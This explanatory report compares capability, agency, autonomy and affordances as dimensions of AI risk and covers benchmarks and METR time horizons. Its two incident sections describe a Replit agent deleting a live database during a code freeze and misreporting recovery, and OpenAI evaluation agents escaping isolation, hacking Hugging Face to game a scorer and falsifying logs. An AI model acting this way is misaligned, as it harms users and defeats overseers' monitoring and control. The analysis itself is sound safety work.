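# Capability, agency and autonomy as separate dimensions of AI risk

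## What do capability, agency and autonomy mean?

Researchers, companies and regulators use capability, agency and autonomy to judge how much risk an artificial intelligence (AI) system carries. Capability is what the system can do. Agency is how far it chooses its actions to achieve a goal, and autonomy is how far it acts without people stepping in. A fourth concept, affordances, refers to the actions available to the system where it runs, through its tools, accounts and network connection.

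The word "agent" is often used without distinguishing capability, agency and autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that it still has no standard definition, and they trace the disagreement to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science. Leading companies also define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes working without help. Anthropic defines them by whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. A program could easily meet one of these definitions but not the other.

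### The four terms

Capability is what a system can do when someone prompts it well and equips it properly, whether or not it would do so unprompted. A locksmith can open his neighbour's front door even if he never does. Similarly, a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue it or answer questions about it, may be able to find a flaw in a bank's software even if nobody has asked it to look. Assessors use a separate term, propensity, for what a system tends to do. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers requires companies to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and its affordances, as well as its capabilities.

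Two accountants with the same training have different affordances if one can sign on the company's bank account and the other can only prepare the payment. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of machine examples: a weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Access to people also counts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a system confined to an isolated test computer has some affordances, because it can interact with its human operators.

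Agency here means the degree to which a system selects its actions for their effect on some goal. A person looking for lost keys shows agency when she tries the coat, then the car, and stops when she has the keys. For machines, *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes increasingly sophisticated types of agency. The simplest devices only react, like a robot vacuum that turns whenever it meets an obstacle. A better vacuum keeps track of where it has been. A more sophisticated system, such as a robot taxi, compares routes until it finds one that reaches the destination on time. The most sophisticated taxi scores every route for time, cost and comfort and takes the best trade-off. The measurable core of agency is goal-directedness, which is how far the pursuit of a goal explains what the system does, or how much effort the system spends on reaching a goal.

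Autonomy is the degree to which a deployed system acts without human involvement. A trainee pharmacist has little autonomy while a supervisor checks every prescription, and much more on the day she qualifies, though she knows no more than she did the day before. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) likewise treat an AI agent's autonomy as something its developers decide. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a fairly weak one can run alone if its task is simple enough.

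### Four systems placed on the three dimensions

| System | Capability | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal: one switch | Close to none, and disputed | High: runs all winter on one setting |
| Chess engine | Superhuman, in one game | High within the game | Medium: picks its own moves, but people start and end the game |
| Language model that only answers questions | High and broad | Low, and disputed | Low: waits for a question, and people act on the answer |
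| Coding agent that runs overnight | High and broad | High: picks each step to get the task done | High until someone looks in the morning |

The thermostat is the traditional hard case. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which takes the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats it as borderline because two descriptions of about equal simplicity fit it. One is a reaction (if the room is colder than the setting, start heating) and the other is an aim (keep the room close to the setting). A falling stone is an easier case because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path better than a desire to reach the ground does. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, is better described by an aim. A mechanical description of the neural network that proposes its moves would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A chess engine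 rates high on agency for the same reason.

Not everyone accepts that the thermostat is even a borderline agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) supports the common intuition that it merely reacts, since nothing inside it evaluates alternatives. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a single answer. They argue that an observer must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Its behaviour perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", so fitting some goal cannot be enough to make a system an agent. The thermostat's autonomy, however, is hardly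 in doubt, because it needs nobody to operate it.

For the question-answering model, the dispute is about what counts as a goal. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text has none. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) uses Dennett's test, under which a system has goals if attributing them helps to predict its behaviour, and concludes that such a model has the goal of accurate text prediction. (A pocket calculator fails this test because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.) The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bengio and colleagues mean preferences about what happens in the world after the text is produced, and a model can aim to predict the next word well without having any. Developers tune the chat systems that people actually use on instructions and human ratings, which Bengio and colleagues think typically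 does make a model goal-directed. This is why the table entry is "low" rather than "none".

The last two rows may well contain the same model. The difference comes from scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act repeatedly, and from someone's decision to leave it running. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that one underlying model can have hugely different profiles depending on its environment and the tools developers attach to it. The table therefore classifies systems as deployed. If the developers changed one setting so that the coding agent had to wait for approval before each command, its autonomy would drop to low, while its capability and goal would stay the same.

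### How other authors divide the same ground

Few authors distinguish these terms in exactly this way. The table compares five accounts, including an early and widely used list from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*.

| Source | What makes up agency | Where capability sits | What autonomy means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues; Fornasiere and colleagues | Affordances, goal-directedness, intelligence | Inside agency, as intelligence | Not a separate part |
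| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | Partly inside, through planning and intentionality | Starting to act unprompted and, at a higher level, relying on learning |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Partly inside, through planning | Roughly, directness of impact |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Inside, spread over the last three | Acting without external direction or control |
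| Feng and colleagues | Being able to form an intention and carry it out, tools included | Separate from autonomy | Operating without user involvement |

Chan and colleagues list properties that make a system more agentic, rather than defining what an agent is. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between, and long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers and writes the notes, while a more agentic system does all of this given only the topic. They avoid the word autonomy because, they argue, it mixes several phenomena. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, and so are autonomous, but they have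 no agency in this account because they act only within the factory and affect only the product. They also lack agency under the narrower definition, because a robot that repeats a fixed movement is not choosing it for its effect.

Dung adopted part of that list. He defines efficacy as the ability to affect the world without anyone's mediation, and intentionality as acting for reasons, which he thinks may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them. Goal-directedness comes first among his five dimensions. He would not call a robot that picked its movements at random an agent, even if it could start up by itself and knock over furniture, because its movements would have no goal. He regards the other four dimensions as conceptually independent, so a system can be high on any of them and low on the rest. There may therefore be no answer to whether system A is more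 of an agent than system B, unless A is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems from 0 to 5 on each of their four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo gets 3, 1, 2 and 1, in that order, and a Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, scores lower than AlphaGo on autonomy (2) and higher on everything else. The efficacy grade combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is (simulated, reached only through people, or physical). A system with slight control over physical objects can therefore get the same grade as one with considerable influence that runs entirely through people. Combining the two is sensible for estimating harm, but a reader who sees only the grade can't tell whether it reflects capability or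 affordances.

Of the five accounts, the one by Feng and colleagues comes closest to this report's usage of autonomy, but it differs on agency. They imagine an agent that can call only a calculator and works through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. They give it low agency and high autonomy. A second agent, which has many tools and regularly asks its user for feedback, has higher agency and lower autonomy. The two agents' ratings for agency differ because of their tools, or affordances, which don't determine whether either agent pursues a goal.

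### Where the word autonomy came from

The concept of autonomy came to AI from two sources, one of which is engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and forward to the levels that car makers and regulators now use for automated driving. In the engineering sense, autonomy is about who does the work.

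A second sense of autonomy comes from moral philosophy, where it means self-government, or acting on reasons and principles that are one's own. Some writing about machines keeps part of this meaning. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) imagines a household robot that has left the dishes unwashed and, when its owner asks why, replies that its joints are beginning to rust and that washing up would make them worse. According to the paper, if such conversations routinely go well, the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook uses a third sense, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has learned. Dung includes this sense in his higher level of autonomy.

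Whether a coding agent counts as autonomous depends on the definition. An engineer would call it autonomous because it works all night alone. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) classes a coding agent working for a developer as "delegated". He reserves "autonomous" for agents over which nobody holds a revocable mandate, such as a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Under his definition, how long an agent runs unattended makes no difference. That is a drawback for judging risk, since a mistake made while nobody is watching goes uncorrected whoever holds the mandate.

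### Why intelligence stays outside agency

The proposal to build capable AI without agency rests on the three-pillar account. Bengio and colleagues start from decision theory, the study of choice, and ask what a system needs to make choices that matter. It needs affordances, which give it options to choose between. It also needs goal-directedness, which they define as a broken symmetry, meaning that the system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but it acquires one if its makers count one category double in training. Finally, the system needs intelligence, by which they mean knowledge and the ability to learn, remember and reason. Each pillar is a matter of degree. They claim that a system must have all three to pose the dangers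 they describe, and that removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote more cautiously that removing a pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks".

This is a reasonable account of dangerous agents, but it treats intelligence as part of agency, which makes it awkward to use when asking how capability and agency relate. Neither paper gives a formula, but one can picture the pillars as three numbers multiplied together. If any of them is zero, agency is zero, so a brilliant system without goals is not an agent. As long as all three are above zero, raising intelligence raises agency by definition. Reporting that smarter models are more agentic would therefore not be a discovery. The accounts of Dung and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel share this problem to some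 extent. Dung expects long-range planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity a critical dimension of an agent's overall capability.

In the narrower sense, agency means selecting actions to achieve a goal. Intelligence counts as part of capability, and affordances are treated separately. Bengio and colleagues' description of their proposed Scientist AI as "non-agentic" has to be restated in these terms before anyone can test it. They mean that the system would have no goals and very few affordances, but would be as capable as they could make it.

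Even in the narrower sense, agency above the lowest levels requires some capability. A robot taxi that chooses among routes, for example, needs a map and a way to estimate travel times. The connection may also be deeper. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that intelligence and agency had to evolve together in nature, because acting and seeing what happens is a primary way of learning. Abel and colleagues consider the relationship poorly understood and leave open whether either requires the other. Because the narrower sense doesn't settle these questions by definition, evidence can help answer them.

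## Why judge risk on three dimensions and not one?

An AI system's danger depends partly on its capability, but two copies of the same model carry different risks if one answers a chemist's questions while the other runs a laboratory unattended over the weekend. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a more capable AI is not simply a more dangerous one, because its effects also depend on what people permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

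The case for three dimensions rests on what has to happen before an AI system does serious harm. First, the system has to be able to cause the harm. A language model that cannot find flaws in a bank's software won't break into the bank, whoever asks it to, so capability limits the harm. The limit also depends on the system's affordances, such as what it is connected to. A simple timer could flood a valley if someone wired it to the gates of a dam.

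Something must also direct the ability towards harm. Often this is a person or bad luck, but with enough agency it can be the system itself. A net can stop a brick that slides off a roof because the brick doesn't change course to avoid it, but a burglar who finds the front door locked tries the windows. Similarly, blocking a highly agentic system's route to its goal may only lead it to select another. The goal needn't be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that extra resources or continued operation could help a system reach unrelated goals, though whether a given system acts on this depends on its design and constraints.

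Autonomy matters for the last condition, which is that nobody stops the process in time. People can prevent a harm only if they can notice it and respond before it becomes irreversible. A person who approves each action can catch a mistake before it happens, provided she understands what she is approving. If an agent works overnight, she may notice a mistake eight hours late. She can still correct an error in a draft report by then, but not a payment that the bank can't recall.

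### What remains when one dimension is low

A system with hardly any agency can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. An image generator has no goal of humiliating anyone, but people use such programs to make fake nude pictures of people they know. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, lists these pictures with cyberattacks among the fastest-growing kinds of misuse. The user supplies the aim and takes every step, so the system's autonomy can be close to zero as well. Lowering agency or autonomy further would not help, but removing the model's ability to make such pictures would, and so would catching the user.

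A robotic lawn mower has little capability but works for hours with nobody watching, so it can run over a hedgehog at night. A fence or a rule against mowing after dark would prevent this. So would more capability, because a mower that could recognise a hedgehog could stop. A scale on which more capability always means more risk would wrongly rate this safer mower as more dangerous.

Some agents pursue the wrong goal very persistently and harm nobody. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It found that it could score by collecting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race. The program chose its own moves and had a goal its makers did not intend, but it could only steer a simulated boat. A superhuman chess engine, likewise, can only play chess. Making either one better at its game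 would not make it more dangerous, because it lacks the affordances to cause harm. None of the three dimensions quite captures this limit, which is a reason to ask later whether three are enough.

These cases also show why one can't simply multiply the readings together. If agency is zero, the product puts the risk at zero, even though the fake pictures exist. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against any universal multiplication formula because different routes to harm depend on different factors. The three-pillar account, in which removing any one pillar removes most of the danger, is easier to defend because it covers only loss of control, not misuse.

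### The autonomy, generality and intelligence diagram

The best-known alternative to these three dimensions is a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Its three overlapping circles represent autonomy ("independence of action"), generality ("breadth of scope") and intelligence ("task competence"). The area where all three overlap represents artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.

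The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adopted the diagram in its first edition, which more than 100 conference participants helped to revise, and kept it in the second. Both editions give AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower as examples of systems that are easy to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in one field but neither of the other properties, and the lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would combine autonomy with intelligence, but both editions consider its risk of loss of control negligible because it could only drive. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to align with human intentions or to control. Both editions conclude that developers can make a system more trustworthy by leaving out any one of the three, and they set out a line of research for each.

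| Circle | Nearest equivalent | How to limit it (2025 edition) | How to limit it (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy and agency, merged | Train systems that lack agency or autonomy | Restrict what an agent can affect, for instance by confining it to a closed test environment |
| Generality | Breadth of capability | Exclude risky fields of knowledge and behaviour | Suppress abilities in high-risk fields after training |
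| Intelligence | Depth of capability | Limit ability within a field | Match the system's ability to the difficulty and danger of the task |

Two of the circles therefore divide up capability, which is useful because a single capability score would hide the difference between the car and a system that can drive, write software and negotiate a contract. Agency has no circle. Autonomy covers part of it, because "independence of action" could describe either a machine that runs without supervision or one that chooses its own means to an end. Intelligence may cover part of it too, since Song and colleagues define intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals". By that definition AlphaFold is a slightly odd example, because the goals it helps to accomplish belong to biologists.

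Because the boundary is loose, leaving out the "A" has meant two different remedies. In 2025 it meant training systems that lacked "agency/autonomy". In 2026 it meant limiting an agent's ability to influence the world, which is a limit on affordances. A system without goals has no reason to get past such limits, but a goal-directed agent may, because limiting what it can do doesn't remove its goal.

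The inference about the self-driving car should also be read as covering only the risk of losing control over cars, which can be negligible even when the risk of being run over by one is considerable. Neither edition gives an example of a system with generality and intelligence but no autonomy. A broadly capable model that only answers questions would be one, and it might be easy to control but still very useful to a criminal.

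### A coding agent deletes a database, July 2025

Two incidents show what the separation adds in practice. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software, and deleted a live database. According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a report from a German technology news site, Lemkin then heard that he could not reverse the deletion and that there were no automatic backups. The AI was wrong about this, and a backup did exist. Lemkin himself put the damage in perspective. The data were real but the application was a demonstration, and he had lost about 100 hours of work. (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe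 the loss as a company's "entire codebase", but the other accounts speak of a database.)

Capability explains little of this, because deleting a database takes no great skill and a better-informed agent would probably have done less damage. According to SaaStr's own analysis, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and so could not guide the user towards recovering the data. Agency also explains little, because an ordinary blunder during an ordinary task would produce the same result without any goal that conflicted with Lemkin's.

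The agent's autonomy and affordances explain what happened. It could change live data without anyone's approval, and the freeze evidently did not stop it. Heise reports that Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running the application, so one command run as an experiment could destroy live data. SaaStr adds that users could discuss plans with the agent only in a place where it could also do damage.

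Replit's fixes followed the same pattern. Fortune (2025) lists automatic separation of the development database from the live one, better ways to undo changes, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent sees live data through a read-only copy for most applications. The separation and the read-only copy remove an affordance, the planning mode reduces autonomy, and better recovery gives people more time before a mistake becomes permanent. None of these measures makes the model less capable or changes its goals.

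### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

The second incident was far larger. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. Agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart, and in many cases offline, found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

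*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report on the agents' conduct, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents made mistakes, so the finer counts below are approximate.

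Capability was clearly necessary. OpenAI reports that the agents exploited previously unknown security flaws, which a weaker model could not have done. The investigators concluded that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

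The agents' reasons for attacking at all concern their agency. Many of their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to trick the program that would score them, and they broke into Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scoring program worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scoring program in their reasoning. Only 21 expressed a wish to help other agents or the group, although elsewhere many of the agents risked failing their own tasks to do so.

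None of this served even the agents' own purpose. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't. They already had a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks.

The transcripts make it hard to attribute the attack to ignorance. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent's reasoning reads: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried. The agents resemble the burglar at the window, although their written reasoning contains little sign of hostility towards Hugging Face.

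In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production scaffolding and standing instructions. The model's skill presumably changes far less, so a score for cybersecurity skill would not reflect most of this difference in behavior.

Autonomy determined how long the incident lasted. Many agents ran for days. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not apply it to these evaluations. The company estimates with hindsight that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and one OpenAI team had already noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders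 who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much this mattered, and the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after agents had gone on to gain control of one of its research clusters.

Agents also threatened oversight by falsifying entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators saw were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people, but people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

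People eventually stopped the agents, so the incident fell short of a full loss of control, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

If we consider lowering one dimension at a time, the two incidents turn out to need different repairs. A single danger rating would correctly place the second above the first, but it would not show this difference. In the first, a less capable agent or one with weaker goals might still have deleted the database, while a requirement to ask for approval would probably have saved it. In the second, less capable agents could not have broken out, agents that stopped when a task proved impossible would have had little reason to, and monitoring might have ended the run before the break-in. OpenAI's response accordingly covers more than Replit's did. It includes training models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely, as well as stronger isolation and compulsory monitoring.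 For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Would two dimensions do?

An extra dimension makes every assessment slower and more open to dispute, so it needs a justification. A fair test is whether it can change while the others stay the same, and whether people would respond to that change differently than to a change in the others.

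Merging agency with autonomy, as the circle diagram does, is simpler but hides differences that matter for risk. The two often occur together in today's products, because the main reason to give a system a goal is to avoid supervising every step. But the lawn mower has much autonomy and little agency, while an agent that plans a complicated purchase but must ask before spending anything has much agency and little autonomy. The mower needs a fence. The purchasing agent's safety depends on the person who approves the spending, so one would want to know whether the agent chooses what to tell her in order to influence her answer. On a merged scale, both systems would get a medium score, which would not show which problem to look for.

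Autonomy matters as long as people can still interrupt a system, because it affects how soon they would know that they should. Another proposal would drop it and keep only capability and agency, because a sufficiently capable agent could take whatever freedom people had withheld. The events of July 2026 lend this some support, since OpenAI had confined its agents and they got out. But the agents got as far as they did partly because nobody was watching those runs, and Hugging Face did manage to shut them out. The proposal would be more persuasive for systems so capable that no human intervention could work, but in that case people would already have lost control.

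The remaining pair, capability and autonomy, handles misuse and accidents reasonably well, and an assessor who had used it on Replit's agent would have missed nothing important. It fails when a system looks for ways around its safeguards. An engineer can work out how often a random fault would get past a barrier, but a system pursuing a goal may find a gap that a random fault would almost never hit. Agency is therefore most worth measuring in capable systems, and can safely be ignored in a simple machine such as a lawn mower. If greater capability reliably brought agency with it, there would be less reason to measure agency separately.

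### Should affordances count as a fourth?

By the same test, affordances have a strong claim. They can change while everything else stays the same, as when Replit gave its agent a read-only copy of the live data, and the remedy is distinctive and often cheap. They also explain the chess engine, which the three dimensions can't do without strain. The three-pillar account already gives affordances a pillar of their own, and Sienicki and Sienicki list access separately from capability and autonomy among the conditions for an AI system to bring about a catastrophe by itself. (They list persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards too, which shows how quickly such lists grow.)

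The main objection is that affordances depend more on the setting than on the system. A developer can measure a model's capability before release, but customers will later connect it to thousands of different tools and may add new ones at any time. Autonomy has the same problem to a lesser degree, since customers also decide how closely to supervise the model. Assessors also risk counting tools twice, because they usually measure capability with some tools attached.

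A more serious difficulty is that a system may gain affordances nobody gave it. Lemkin's agent used access that Replit had given it. OpenAI's agents began with very little and used their skill to acquire more, including a means of communication, a route to the internet and other people's computers. A list of permitted tools is a fairly good guide to what a weak system can reach, but it describes only where a strong one starts. What a strong system can reach after a few days depends on its capability and on whether it has a goal that gives it a reason to seek more access.

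It therefore makes sense to record affordances as a fourth item when assessing a particular deployment, and to be less reassured by a short list of permitted tools the more capable the system is. A model that has not yet been deployed has no setting to describe, so an assessor can only state which affordances she has assumed. That assumption also needs checking, since OpenAI had tested and validated the closed environment from which its agents escaped.

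## How is capability measured, and what does a score leave out?

Capability is the easiest of the three dimensions to test before release, because an assessor can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. This is one reason companies' safety rules rely so heavily on capability thresholds.

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. An index merges many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a difficulty for every benchmark and an ability for every model, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. An index is useful for ranking models, but its points have no natural unit, so one can't tell from a score of 170 whether a model could break into a bank.

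Tests of specific dangerous abilities answer that sort of question more directly. One is ExploitGym, the set of break-in tasks that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July 2026. Such tests can become too easy within months. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another cybersecurity test. Once a model gets everything right, the test can't show how much further its ability goes.

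Assessors also measure the length of task that a system can complete, which has the advantage of a unit that everyone understands.

### METR's time horizon

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

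METR starts by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to its successes and failures:

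P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t changes the logarithm by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives exactly one half.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.7. These numbers are invented, and they give the following success rates:

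| Length of task for a person | Chance of success (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

METR works backwards from an agent's successes and failures to find the h and β that fit them best. The same curve gives horizons for other levels of reliability. The invented agent's 80% horizon is about one hour, and its 99% horizon would be two and a half minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring those accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

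METR put GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest figures and their uncertainty

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) gave METR's estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

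| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

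The last interval is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and few long ones remained to show where it would fail. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had been timed with people doing them, and the times for the rest were estimates. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result from The Information, a technology news site. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The "working week" figure is approximate because most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

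The rate of growth is uncertain too. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the January set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. Part of the difference came from the choice of tasks. With the January set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

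Equal multiples of task length may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

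### How uneven capability is

An overall score can hide differences between fields. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an Epoch AI analysis, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

The differences are much larger on paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, running at high effort, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra had led Epoch's overall index.

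Performance also varies within a single profession. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on research tasks that the company's staff gave to agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents also did better on shorter tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures were lower in March, at 23% and 13%, but OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate.

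These rates put the 50% point for OpenAI's everyday research below four hours, far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. These multiples are less certain than the basic finding of a gap, because they depend on horizons he reconstructed from Epoch's index. Part of the gap may come from how the hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas an estimate made inside a company presumably assumes someone who knows the project, and a job that takes an insider two hours might take a newcomer all day.

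Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the kind of task. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with results that software can check, and developers can train models intensively on such work. Judgement is harder to train and to test. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that when Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of its index, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

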